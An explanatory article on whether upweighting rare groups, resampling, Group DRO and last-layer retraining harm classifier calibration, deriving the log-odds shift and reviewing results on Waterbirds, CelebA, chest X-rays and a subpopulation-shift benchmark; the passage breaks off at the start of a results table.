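# Upweighting Minority Groups and Calibration: Does Better Worst-Group Accuracy Cost Reliable Confidence?

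## What do worst-group accuracy, upweighting and calibration error measure?

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. Most classifiers also output a number between 0 and 1 for each label, which people read as a probability and use to make decisions. For example, a doctor may treat a patient whose risk of a disease is 20% but wait if it is 5%. Such decisions make sense only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

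Classifiers tend to do badly on kinds of examples that were rare in their training data. A common remedy is to retrain with more weight on the rare kinds, which usually raises accuracy where it was lowest but doesn't guarantee that the model's probabilities are reliable. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compares three versions of a classifier that flags toxic online comments. The ordinary version had a calibration error of 0.013, meaning that its confidence and accuracy differed by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Weighting comments by the rarity of their group raised the error to 0.042, and focusing training on whichever group had the highest loss raised it to 0.134. How worrying these increases are depends on what calibration error measures and which population it is measured on.

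### Groups, and the Waterbirds dataset

The usual test case is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made this dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is an *attribute*, a property of an example other than its label. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label well even though it has nothing to do with the bird. Each combination of label and background is a *group*, which gives four groups.

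| Group | Training images | Share | One divided by the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 1.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 4.5 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 26.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 85.6 |

(Some later papers assign these counts to the wrong groups, swapping land and water.) The groups' shares of the training set are its *group mix*. A *group shift* is a difference between this mix and the mix in a test set or in deployment.

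Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and ℓ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every image counts equally, so a model that got all 56 waterbirds on land wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average training accuracy, and ERM does little to discourage this. *Worst-group accuracy* (WGA), the lowest accuracy in any single group, reveals the failure. In one comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM reached 97.0% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 63.7% on the worst group.

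However, papers define groups differently. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 datasets. It allows groups to be defined by attribute and label together, as in Waterbirds, by an attribute alone, such as patients' sex, or by the label alone, in which case imbalance between groups is ordinary class imbalance.

The choice of weights matters a good deal for probabilities. In the Waterbirds training set, 56 of the 3,554 images with a land background show waterbirds (1.6%), as do 1,057 of the 1,241 with a water background (85%). Weighting the images so that the two backgrounds count equally leaves both percentages unchanged. Weighting them so that the four groups count equally raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.6% to half. Weights that depend on the label change how common the label appears to be, which shifts the log-odds that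 the model learns (the next section derives by how much), while weights that depend only on the background have no such direct effect.

Calibration is also an odd thing to measure within a group defined partly by the label, such as "waterbirds on land". Nobody can know at prediction time that an image belongs to this group, because that depends on the label being predicted. Every bird in the group is a waterbird, so the only calibrated probability of "waterbird" within it is 1. Measuring calibration for female patients is more ordinary, because the hospital already knows each patient's sex and only some of the women fall ill.

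Accuracy on waterbirds on land is the share of those waterbirds that the model correctly labels as waterbirds, which statisticians call recall. It doesn't measure how many landbirds the model wrongly calls waterbirds. Yang and colleagues point out that WGA in general is essentially a recall, and reflects neither precision (how often a predicted label is right) nor calibration error.

### Four ways to favour a rare group

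*Upweighting* multiplies the loss of each example by a factor that depends on its group. A common choice is one divided by the group's share of the training data, as in the last column of the table, which makes one waterbird on land count as much as 62 landbirds on land. The idea comes from importance weighting, an older statistical technique. Kimura and Hino (2024) explain in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that if each example's loss is multiplied by the ratio of its probability in a target population to its probability in the training population, the expected training loss equals the expected loss in the target population. Upweighting therefore trains the model for a population with a different group mix. This is exact in principle but numerically unstable with small samples. On Waterbirds, for example, 56 images of waterbirds on land must represent a quarter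 of the target population.

*Resampling* pursues the same target by changing how often examples appear in training. Sagawa and colleagues upweighted this way, drawing from each group with equal probability. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, instead discarded data until every group was the size of the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. The resulting models still reached 89.1% WGA, compared with 87.6% for equal-probability sampling of the full data.

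*Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, has no fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues define its objective as the loss of the worst group:

max over groups g of the average loss in g

The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times that group's loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and then updates the model on the weighted loss. A group with high loss gains weight whether or not it is rare. However, a large network can fit every training image perfectly, which leaves no loss in any group for the algorithm to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues got large gains only after they stopped the networks from fitting the training set so closely, either by strongly penalizing large parameters or by ending training early.

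*Last-layer retraining* changes only the network's final layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network with ERM on all the data, discard its final layer, and fit a new one on a smaller set with groups of equal size. They call this deep feature reweighting (DFR). It works because the earlier layers have already learned to represent the bird, and the low worst-group accuracy came mostly from how heavily the final layer weighted the background. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, a network trained by ERM on ordinary Waterbirds images classified about 94% of the worst group correctly.

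All four methods improve WGA, the measure they target. In the comparison where ERM had 63.7% WGA, upweighting reached 88.0% and Group DRO 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.1% and 93.5%, respectively. Kirichenko and colleagues report that last-layer retraining raised WGA from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. I would not compare these gains across papers, because ERM's own WGA differs between them. It was 63.7% and 74.9% in these two comparisons, and 85.5% in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, who searched widely over training settings for the best WGA. None of these figures measures calibration. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) observe in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* that researchers still judge this kind of training almost entirely by WGA.

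### Calibration and its error

Take all the predictions that a model makes with confidence 0.8. If the model is calibrated, 80% of them are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

P(predicted label is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A finite test set rarely has many predictions at exactly the same confidence, so in practice one sorts them into bins, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

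ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n the total, accₘ the share of the bin's predictions that are right, and confₘ their average confidence.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 with confidence 0.9, and 54 of them (90%) are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. It makes the other 40 with confidence 0.7, but only 20 of them (50%) are right, so the gap is 0.2. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

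In *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) prefer to call ECE *estimated* calibration error, because it is calculated from a sample and can change a lot with the number of bins. They also point out that a model can score zero by predicting the overall frequency of each label for every input. A low ECE is therefore not evidence that a model can tell one case from another.

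ECE also has more than one version. The formula above uses *confidence*, the probability the model assigns to the label it picked. A clinical risk model instead reports the probability of one particular outcome, so we want to know whether 10% of the patients given a 10% risk fall ill. Silva Filho and colleagues note that the two versions can give different values even when there are only two labels.

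*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts disease 1 for half of its patients and disease 2 for the other half, always with confidence 0.6. It is right for 20% of the first group and 100% of the second. Its overall accuracy is therefore 60% and its confidence ECE is zero, but the confidence each patient receives differs by 0.4 from the model's accuracy for their predicted disease.

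A two-label example is closer to what upweighting can do. Suppose a model gives 50 birds a waterbird probability of 0.8, and 30 of them are waterbirds. It gives another 50 a probability of 0.2, and none of them are waterbirds. The model predicts waterbird for the first 50 and landbird for the rest, each time with confidence 0.8, and it is right 80 times out of 100. Confidence ECE is therefore zero. But every waterbird probability is too high by 0.2, so ECE computed on those probabilities is 0.2. Raising one label's probability everywhere makes the model overconfident when it predicts that label and underconfident when it predicts the other, and these errors can cancel in confidence ECE. A paper's finding that ECE barely changed after reweighting can therefore depend on which ECE it used.

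### Calibrated for which population?

A model's ECE depends on the population it is measured on as well as on the model. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, suppose the 60 well-calibrated ones concern a majority group and the 40 overconfident ones a minority. The ECE is 0 on the majority alone and 0.2 on the minority alone. In a population where the minority makes up 10% of cases, the same model has an ECE of 0.02.

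The Waterbirds test set splits each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds, because otherwise it would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them reliably. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight the four groups' test accuracies by the training mix when they report an average. The choice of weighting also affects ECE. The background is a strong predictor of bird type in the training mix but almost useless in the test set, so a model can have a low ECE on the unweighted test images and a high one when they are weighted to match the training mix, or the reverse.

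Surana's toxicity classifier shows the same thing with real comments. Under ERM the overall error of 0.013 comes mostly from the 18,217 test comments, out of 20,000, that mention no identity group, where it is 0.010. On comments that mention white people it is 0.087, and on those that mention Jewish people 0.144, though only 83 comments lie behind that last figure and small samples inflate ECE. With the same bins throughout, the overall ECE of separate groups can never exceed the average of their own ECEs weighted by size, and it can be well below it if one group's overconfidence cancels another's underconfidence. (The Group DRO figures do not quite obey this rule. An error of 0.118 on comments without an identity mention, and similar errors on the rest, cannot average to 0.134, so at least one number must come from a different calculation. The roughly tenfold rise over ERM is safer to lean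 on than the third decimal.)

### Why accuracy and calibration can part ways

With two labels and the usual threshold of 0.5, accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. Changing every score of 0.9 to 0.99 leaves all predictions the same, so neither average accuracy nor WGA moves, but predictions that were right 90% of the time now carry 99% confidence. Conversely, a model that gave every Waterbirds image a 23% chance of being a waterbird would be perfectly calibrated on data with the training mix, but its WGA would be zero because it would never predict "waterbird".

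Accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions during ordinary training. Guo and colleagues tracked a deep network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, rose.

For rare groups, improving WGA can conflict directly with calibration. Suppose 30% of the birds in a batch of blurry photos taken on land are waterbirds. A model that gives each bird a waterbird probability of 0.3 is calibrated on the batch, but it classifies them all as landbirds and so misses every waterbird. Raising the probability to 0.6 makes the model classify every bird as a waterbird, including all the actual waterbirds. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, WGA rises, but the probability is now twice the true frequency.

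## Why does upweighting a group change predicted probabilities?

In the blurry-photo example, raising the waterbird probability from 0.3 to 0.6 made the model find every waterbird but also made it poorly calibrated. Upweighting causes the same change through the loss. Suppose the batch has 30 waterbirds and 70 landbirds, and each waterbird counts 3.5 times. The waterbirds then count as 105 birds out of a weighted total of 175, or 60%, so the model with the lowest weighted loss outputs a waterbird probability of 0.6.

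### The log-odds shift

The general rule takes a few lines of calculus. Under log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, a model that gives label 1 (say, waterbird) the probability q loses −log q if the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) if it is 0. Let p(x) be the true probability of label 1 for the input x in the training population, and w(y,a) the weight on examples with label y and attribute a. Assume for now that x reveals a, as a photo reveals its background. For inputs like x, the average weighted loss is

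−w(1,a) · p · log q − w(0,a) · (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

This is lowest where its derivative with respect to q is zero, which happens when

q / (1 − q) = [w(1,a) / w(0,a)] · p / (1 − p)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the *odds* of label 1, and its logarithm is the *logit* of p. Taking logarithms on both sides gives

logit q(x) = logit p(x) + log[w(1,a) / w(0,a)]

The last term is the *log-odds shift*. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, prove that the same shift occurs with every differentiable, strictly proper loss, including log loss and squared error. A loss is strictly proper if, without weights, only the true probability minimises its expected value. With more than two labels, the prediction that minimises weighted log loss is each label's true probability multiplied by its weight, with the results rescaled to sum to one.

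The shift depends only on the ratio of the two labels' weights at a given attribute value. If the weights depend on the attribute alone, the ratio is one and the ideal probabilities don't change. Such weights change how often each kind of input appears but not how labels depend on inputs, which Kimura and Hino call covariate shift. If the weights depend on the label alone, as in ordinary class weighting, every input gets the same shift. If they depend on both, the shift can differ between attribute values.

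The most common group weights, one divided by the group's share of the training data, are of that last kind. The shift then equals the logarithm of the number of label-0 examples per label-1 example at that attribute value. On Waterbirds this is log(3,498/56) = 4.13 for land backgrounds and log(184/1,057) = −1.75 for water backgrounds, so the waterbird probability rises on land and falls on water. If fog hides the bird and only the background is visible, these shifts turn the earlier waterbird frequencies of 1.6% on land and 85% on water into 50% on both. The weights exactly cancel the background's information about the label, which stops a model from relying on it. Resampling the groups equally, or refitting the last layer on equal groups, has the same ideal solution.

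### Blond hair in CelebA

Waterbirds is artificial, and its two shifts point in opposite directions. CelebA, the other standard image benchmark, consists of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond from non-blond hair, and the attribute is the person's sex. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) list the same counts for its 162,770 training images.

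| Sex | Not blond | Blond | Share blond | Not blond per blond | Log-odds shift with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 66,874 | 1,387 | 2.0% | 48.2 | 3.88 |
| Women | 71,629 | 22,880 | 24.2% | 3.13 | 1.14 |

If 10% of the people are blond in photos where the hair colour is hard to make out, the odds of blond hair are 1 to 9. Equal group weights multiply these odds by 48.2 for men and by 3.13 for women, which raises the predicted probability of blond hair to 84% for men and 26% for women. Other weights would change these probabilities quite differently.

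| What the weights equalise | A man whose true probability is 10% | A woman whose true probability is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 10% | 10% |
| The two sexes | 10% | 10% |
| The two hair colours | 39% | 39% |
| All four groups | 84% | 26% |

Giving the hair colours equal total weight inflates every predicted probability of blond hair but keeps people in the same order. Giving the four groups equal total weight can also change the order. For example, a man whose true probability is 10% gets a prediction of 84%, while a woman whose true probability is 50% gets 76%.

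Upweighting affects accuracy because the model labels a person blond when the predicted probability exceeds the usual threshold of 0.5. When the groups have equal weight, the ideal model labels a man blond once his true probability of being blond exceeds 2.0%, and a woman once hers exceeds 24.2%. These are the shares of blond people among men and women in the training set. Blond men are the smallest group and usually the least accurately classified, so the low threshold for men greatly improves worst-group accuracy, but the same shift makes the predicted probabilities wrong.

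How wrong the predicted probabilities are depends on how ambiguous the photos are. A shift in log-odds leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged and hardly moves those very close to them. The largest possible change is from 12.6% to 87.4% for men and from 36% to 64% for women. If nearly every photo showed the hair colour clearly, even a shift of 3.88 would add little to the average calibration error. The formula therefore gives the size of the shift but not the ECE, which has to be measured on benchmarks.

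### Calibrated for one group mix at a time

The reweighted model's outputs are the true probabilities in a population in which the weights have changed the size of each group. With equal groups, half the men in that population are blond, and among men who get a probability of 84%, 84% are blond. In the training population, only 10% of those same men would be blond. The ideal ERM model is calibrated for the training population, but its probabilities for these men are far too low for the balanced one.

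Both models can be wrong on a third mix, such as the Waterbirds test set. LaBonte and colleagues list 2,225 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background in that set, so 22% of the birds on either background are waterbirds. For the photo with the bird hidden in fog, the correct probability of a waterbird on this test set is therefore 22%, but neither ERM nor the group-balanced model gives that number. An ECE computed on the unweighted test images would show both ideal models as miscalibrated, although each is perfectly calibrated for the mix it was trained on.

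The CelebA test set is much closer to its training set in group proportions. Of its 7,715 men, 180 (2.3%) are blond, as are 2,480 (20%) of its 12,247 women. The ideal ERM model should be nearly calibrated there, and the ideal group-balanced model should overstate the probability of blond hair for both sexes. So in theory, the same training method should give different calibration results on the two benchmarks.

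ERM's ideal probabilities remain correct under one kind of group shift. If a hospital starts to see a larger share of women than the training data contained, but women and men with given symptoms still fall ill as often as before, each patient's true probability of illness is unchanged. The ideal predictions then stay correct, provided the model can tell the patient's sex and use it. They can become wrong when the frequency of illness changes within a sex.

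All of this assumes that the sizes of the groups change but the mix of examples within each group stays the same. Jo and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds that violates this assumption. Its waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards, in the training set and all seabirds, such as gulls, in the test set. Reweighting the four groups can't reproduce this change because it occurs within a single group.

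### When weights on the attribute alone still matter

Weights that depend only on the attribute do not change the ideal probabilities if the attribute can be determined from the input and the model is flexible enough to use it. If either condition fails, the weights determine how the model trades off errors between groups.

Suppose a clinic has 900 patients from a majority group, of whom 10% are ill, and 100 from a minority group, of whom 30% are ill. The model cannot tell the groups apart, so it predicts the same probability of illness for everyone. Under ERM it predicts 12%, the overall rate. This is 2 percentage points too high for the majority and 18 too low for the minority, but overall ECE is zero. If we weight patients by group alone, so that the two groups count equally, the prediction moves to 20%. It is now 10 points too high for the majority and 10 too low for the minority, and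 overall ECE rises to 0.08. In this case upweighting makes the probabilities better for the minority and worse for the clinic as a whole.

A model can be too limited in the same way even when it is given the attribute. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) construct a problem in which a majority and a minority need different boundaries between the two labels. They then fit a linear classifier, which can draw only one straight line. Ordinary training classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly. Group DRO moved the line, which changed those figures to 83% and 82%. Neither line is correct for both groups, and the training objective determines how the errors are divided between them.

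Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, work out when such a trade-off exists. They consider groups defined by the attribute alone and a model whose loss is smooth and convex in its parameters. The minority has a weight λ in training and a share π in the population where people will use the model. Their bound on the excess loss in that population has two parts. One grows with (λ − π)² and measures the harm from training for the wrong mix. It vanishes if the same predictor is best for both groups, as it would be for a model that could fit each group separately. The other part measures noise from the finite sample and is proportional to

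λ² / n₁ + (1 − λ)² / n₀

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of minority and majority examples. With 100 and 900 examples, raising the minority's weight from 10% to 50% raises this sum from 0.0010 to 0.0028. When one predictor suits both groups, the weights therefore bring only extra noise, and the bound favours ordinary training. When the groups need different predictors, the best λ lies between the minority's share of the training data and its share of the target population. The bound concerns loss rather than ECE, but noisy estimates harm probabilities too. Attribute-only weights that are harmless in an infinite sample can still cost something in a real one.

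### Group DRO and the least-favourable mix

With fixed weights, someone chooses the target mix before training. Group DRO adjusts the weights as it goes, so it is less obvious which population its probabilities describe. The usual answer starts by rewriting its objective. Let R_g(f) be the average loss of model f in group g, and let the shares λ_g describe a mix, so that they are never negative and sum to one. Jo and colleagues write the objective as

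min over models f of max over mixes λ of Σ_g λ_g · R_g(f)

A weighted average of group losses cannot exceed the largest one, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on that group. The inner maximum is therefore the worst group's loss, as before.

We can also reverse the order and minimise over models first. Each mix then has a lowest achievable average loss, and the *least-favourable mix* is the one for which that loss is highest. When a minimax theorem applies, the two orders give the same value, and any Group DRO solution is also a best model for the least-favourable mix. Its probabilities are the ones ERM would aim for if the training data had that mix.

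In the clinic above, mixing the two groups can produce any illness rate from 10% to 30%. Illness is hardest to predict when its rate is closest to 50%, so the least favourable mix consists entirely of minority patients. Group DRO therefore predicts a 30% risk for everyone, which is correct for the minority but 20 points too high for the majority. Its ECE on the whole clinic is 0.18, compared with 0.08 for equal weights and zero for ERM.

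Sagawa and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there are group weights for which the Group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted average loss. The loss must be continuous and convex in the model's parameters, and the set of allowed parameters must be convex and compact. Logistic regression with bounded parameters meets these conditions, but neural networks do not because their losses are not convex in the parameters. For non-convex losses, the paper gives a counterexample with two data points, in which the Group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 but every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

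Two later results show that much of the argument also holds for networks. Słowik and Bottou show that at any local minimum of the Group DRO objective, the average loss on some mix of the groups has zero gradient, provided that there are finitely many groups and their losses are differentiable there. The point need not be a minimum of the loss on that mix and could even be a local maximum, but algorithms that alternate between adjusting the weights and taking gradient steps fail to find solutions of that kind. They conclude that, in practice, running such an algorithm does not differ substantially from minimising the average loss on a well-chosen mix.

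Log loss is convex in the predicted probabilities but not in the network parameters that produce them. *MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) avoids this nonconvexity by optimising over all bounded functions instead of over parameters. Its minimax theorem requires finitely many groups and a bounded loss, so under log loss every label's predicted probability must stay above some fixed positive number. The theorem applies to a real network only to the extent that the network can represent the best predictor for every mix of groups and training finds that predictor. Under log loss, the least favourable mix is the one in which the label remains most uncertain given the input.

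When groups combine label and attribute, Group DRO also shifts the log-odds. Like fixed weights, it changes the ratio of label 1 to label 0 at each attribute value, but the size of the change isn't known until training ends. If the photos showed only the background, the label would be most uncertain when both labels were equally common on each background, and Group DRO would give the same result as equal weights. Real photos show more than the background, and groups that are harder to classify get more than an equal share of the weight.

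When groups depend on the attribute alone, the minimax argument does not ensure that a Group DRO solution is calibrated on every group. Suppose the two groups are the men and women in CelebA and the photos reveal nothing but sex. The lowest possible log loss is 0.55 for women and 0.10 for men, so the least-favourable mix contains only women. A model that gave every man a 40% chance of being blond would have a loss of 0.52 on men. This is still below 0.55, so the model would have the same worst-group loss as one that gave men the correct 2%. ERM would penalise the error. Thudi and Maddison's general theorem is consistent with this result, because it guarantees only that *some* best model for the least-favourable mix solves Group DRO. A practical algorithm keeps a little weight on the men and need not produce such a bad model, but the objective does little to prevent it.

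Słowik and Bottou give a similar warning about a group whose images come from bad cameras. Its loss will stay high with any model, and Group DRO will reduce accuracy on all the other groups for small gains on this one. They suggest first training a separate model on each group to estimate the group's lowest achievable loss, then subtracting that from the group's loss in the objective. In the CelebA example, an error on the men would count again, because the objective would compare each sex's loss with the lowest achievable for that sex.

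### Pneumonia scores that follow the formula

The models so far have been ideal ones that minimise the expected loss exactly. Caplin and colleagues tested whether real networks behave the same way, using 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which are labelled as showing pneumonia. They trained a 121-layer image network with a weight of 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99 on the pneumonia cases and one minus that weight on the others, so a pneumonia case counted 1, 9 or 99 times as much as another X-ray. The largest weight is close to the common choice of one divided by the label's frequency.

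| True probability of pneumonia | Predicted score, weight 0.5 | Predicted score, weight 0.9 | Predicted score, weight 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 92% |

They sorted the scores into ten bins and compared each bin's average score with the share of its X-rays labelled as pneumonia. With a weight of 0.5, the scores matched the observed rates. With the other two weights, the scores were far too high, and the points lay very close to the curves given by the formula. Undoing the shift brought the scores back to the observed rates. A later section discusses this correction.

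Caplin and colleagues show that the formula can hold even if the network cannot determine the true probability of pneumonia for each X-ray. The model only has to be loss-calibrated, which means that, for every score, giving all the X-rays that received it some other score instead would not lower the weighted loss. The formula then links each score to the actual frequency of pneumonia among the X-rays that received it. A loss-calibrated network can still be poor at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

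The evidence from this test is limited to plotted curves, and the weights depended only on the label, so it did not directly test weights that differ by sex or background. The training procedure also favoured the formula. Caplin and colleagues stopped training based on validation loss and averaged each X-ray's final score over 80 networks that had not trained on it. They think the averaging probably explains why the corrected scores were calibrated, even though single deep networks are often overconfident. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), which derives a similar inversion for several labels at once, treats calibration after the correction as an empirical question for each application and algorithm.

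### Networks that fit all their training data

Other experiments seem to contradict the formula. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, with weight ratios from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but this effect had almost disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. By then, networks with 17 different weightings agreed on the label of a test image 82% of the time on average. Networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weights altered the labels no more than changing the starting point did.

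This small effect could be consistent with the formula, because a clear photo of a cat has a true dog probability near zero, and a log-odds shift barely changes a probability that small. Byrd and Lipton tested this explanation by flipping 5% of the training labels at random. A cat photo then has a 5% chance of being labeled "dog", so weighting dogs more than 19 times as heavily as cats should make the ideal model call every cat a dog. The weights still had little effect on how many images the trained networks put in each class, so the formula fails for these networks.

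This happened because the networks had fitted every training image, including the mislabelled ones. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the parameters, which pushes the probability of each training label towards one. Every example's loss then approaches zero, and multiplying it by 256 still leaves it close to zero. A large network can memorise each label separately, whereas the derivation above assumed that the model must assign one probability to a set of similar inputs with mixed labels.

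Earlier theory about simplified linear networks gave Byrd and Lipton reason to expect this. When a straight boundary can separate the training data, long training leads to the boundary farthest from the nearest training points. That boundary depends on where the points are, and counting one of them 256 times doesn't move it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained why the weights lose influence as training proceeds. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) followed the original experiments on several kinds of network and reached consistent conclusions.

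Removing examples has a more lasting effect than changing their weights. When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the images of one animal, the networks classified more test images as the other animal, and upweighting the remaining images of the rarer animal did not undo this. Discarding and weighting are interchangeable in the ideal case, but not in a network that fits every training example, because discarding changes which examples there are to fit.

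*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains what the weights do before their effect fades. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Under ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all these distinctions more evenly by about step 70.

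They reproduce this pattern in a simplified model with squared loss, where they can calculate how long each distinction takes to learn. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, ordinary training takes roughly √R times as long to distinguish rare classes from each other as it does common ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency make the two times equal. But weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, so in this model the weights change only the order and speed of learning, and they affect the resulting model only if training stops early.

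### Early stopping and regularisation

The weights still affect the network if something prevents it from fitting all its training data. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not, even though people often use it for the same purpose. This makes sense because dropout does not penalise the growing parameters that drive the training loss to zero. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not determine why.

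In the ideal case, a weight of 10 multiplies the predicted odds by 10. In a real network, the result also depends on the strength of the regularization penalty and the length of training, which people normally choose without considering their effect on the odds.

Group DRO, as mentioned earlier, has the same dependence. These are the WGA figures of Sagawa and colleagues on the CelebA test set.

| Training | ERM | Group DRO |
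|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, training data fitted almost perfectly | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, Group DRO made no difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even though both networks had reached 100% training accuracy, so the effect of upweighting does not always fade completely.

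LaBonte and colleagues used class weights and class resampling on CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments. They deliberately trained for a long time, using about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. WGA fell sharply as training went on and ended no better than without balancing. They attribute the fall to overfitting on the rare group within the rare class, such as blond men, because the network sees the same few examples repeatedly. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent most of the drop.

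These results are consistent with the pneumonia experiment. Caplin and colleagues stopped early and averaged many networks, so the loss on ambiguous X-rays never vanished and the weights kept their full effect. Byrd and Lipton trained until their networks no longer had to trade errors on one class against errors on another. The formula describes networks like Caplin's well, at least for class weights, but becomes unreliable as the training loss approaches zero.

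However, long training does not calibrate a network, even as the effect of upweighting fades. The network learns to give its training labels probabilities close to one and is likely to be overconfident on new examples too. Its log loss on new data can then rise while its accuracy improves, as in the earlier CIFAR-100 example. Long training therefore tends to replace the log-odds shift, which raises the probability of the upweighted label, with overconfidence, which pushes all probabilities toward zero or one.

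Most of the conditions that preserve the shift in predicted probabilities are also conditions under which upweighting and Group DRO improve WGA. If label-dependent weights produce a large gain in WGA, the networks were probably trained in a way that lets the shift appear. If WGA does not improve and calibration does not change, the networks may have been trained for too long.

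## What happens to calibration error on the standard benchmarks?

Researchers have to measure how much the log-odds shift adds to a real network's ECE. The largest set of measurements comes from SubpopBench, the benchmark in *Change is Hard*. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models for it and published WGA and ECE side by side. Upweighting raised WGA on ten of the twelve datasets. Among those ten, ECE rose on six, fell on three, and did not change on one.

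### How the benchmark was run

The benchmark's 20 training methods include ERM, upweighting, resampling, Group DRO, last-layer retraining (DFR), and others that change the loss or mix training images. Most of the image models start from a pretrained ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters), and the text models from BERT (about 110 million). For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, picked the best, and retrained it with three random seeds.

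They did this under three assumptions about which data have known attributes. The results below are for the most favourable case, where the attributes are known for both the training and the validation data. Upweighting then balances the groups defined by attribute and label together, whereas without the attributes it can balance only the labels.

In this favourable case, Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by WGA on the test set, to find the best each method could achieve. The WGA figures are therefore optimistic. Yang and colleagues did not use ECE to choose the settings.

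| Dataset | What the model predicts | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia on a chest X-ray | Which of two hospital collections the X-ray is from |
| MIMICNotes | Death, from notes on the first 48 hours in hospital | Sex |
| CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR | Whether a chest X-ray shows no disease | Race and sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Sex |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Which of eight identities the comment mentions |
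| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or neither | Whether a negation appears |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor background |

The next table lists WGA and then ECE, both in percent. I ordered the datasets by how rare their rarest label is in training because this turns out to matter.

| Dataset | Rarest label | ERM | Upweighting | Resampling | Group DRO | DFR |
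|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 2% | 0.0 / 0.3 | 19.4 / 37.2 | 1.1 / 4.1 | 19.3 / 29.3 | 22.2 / 41.5 |
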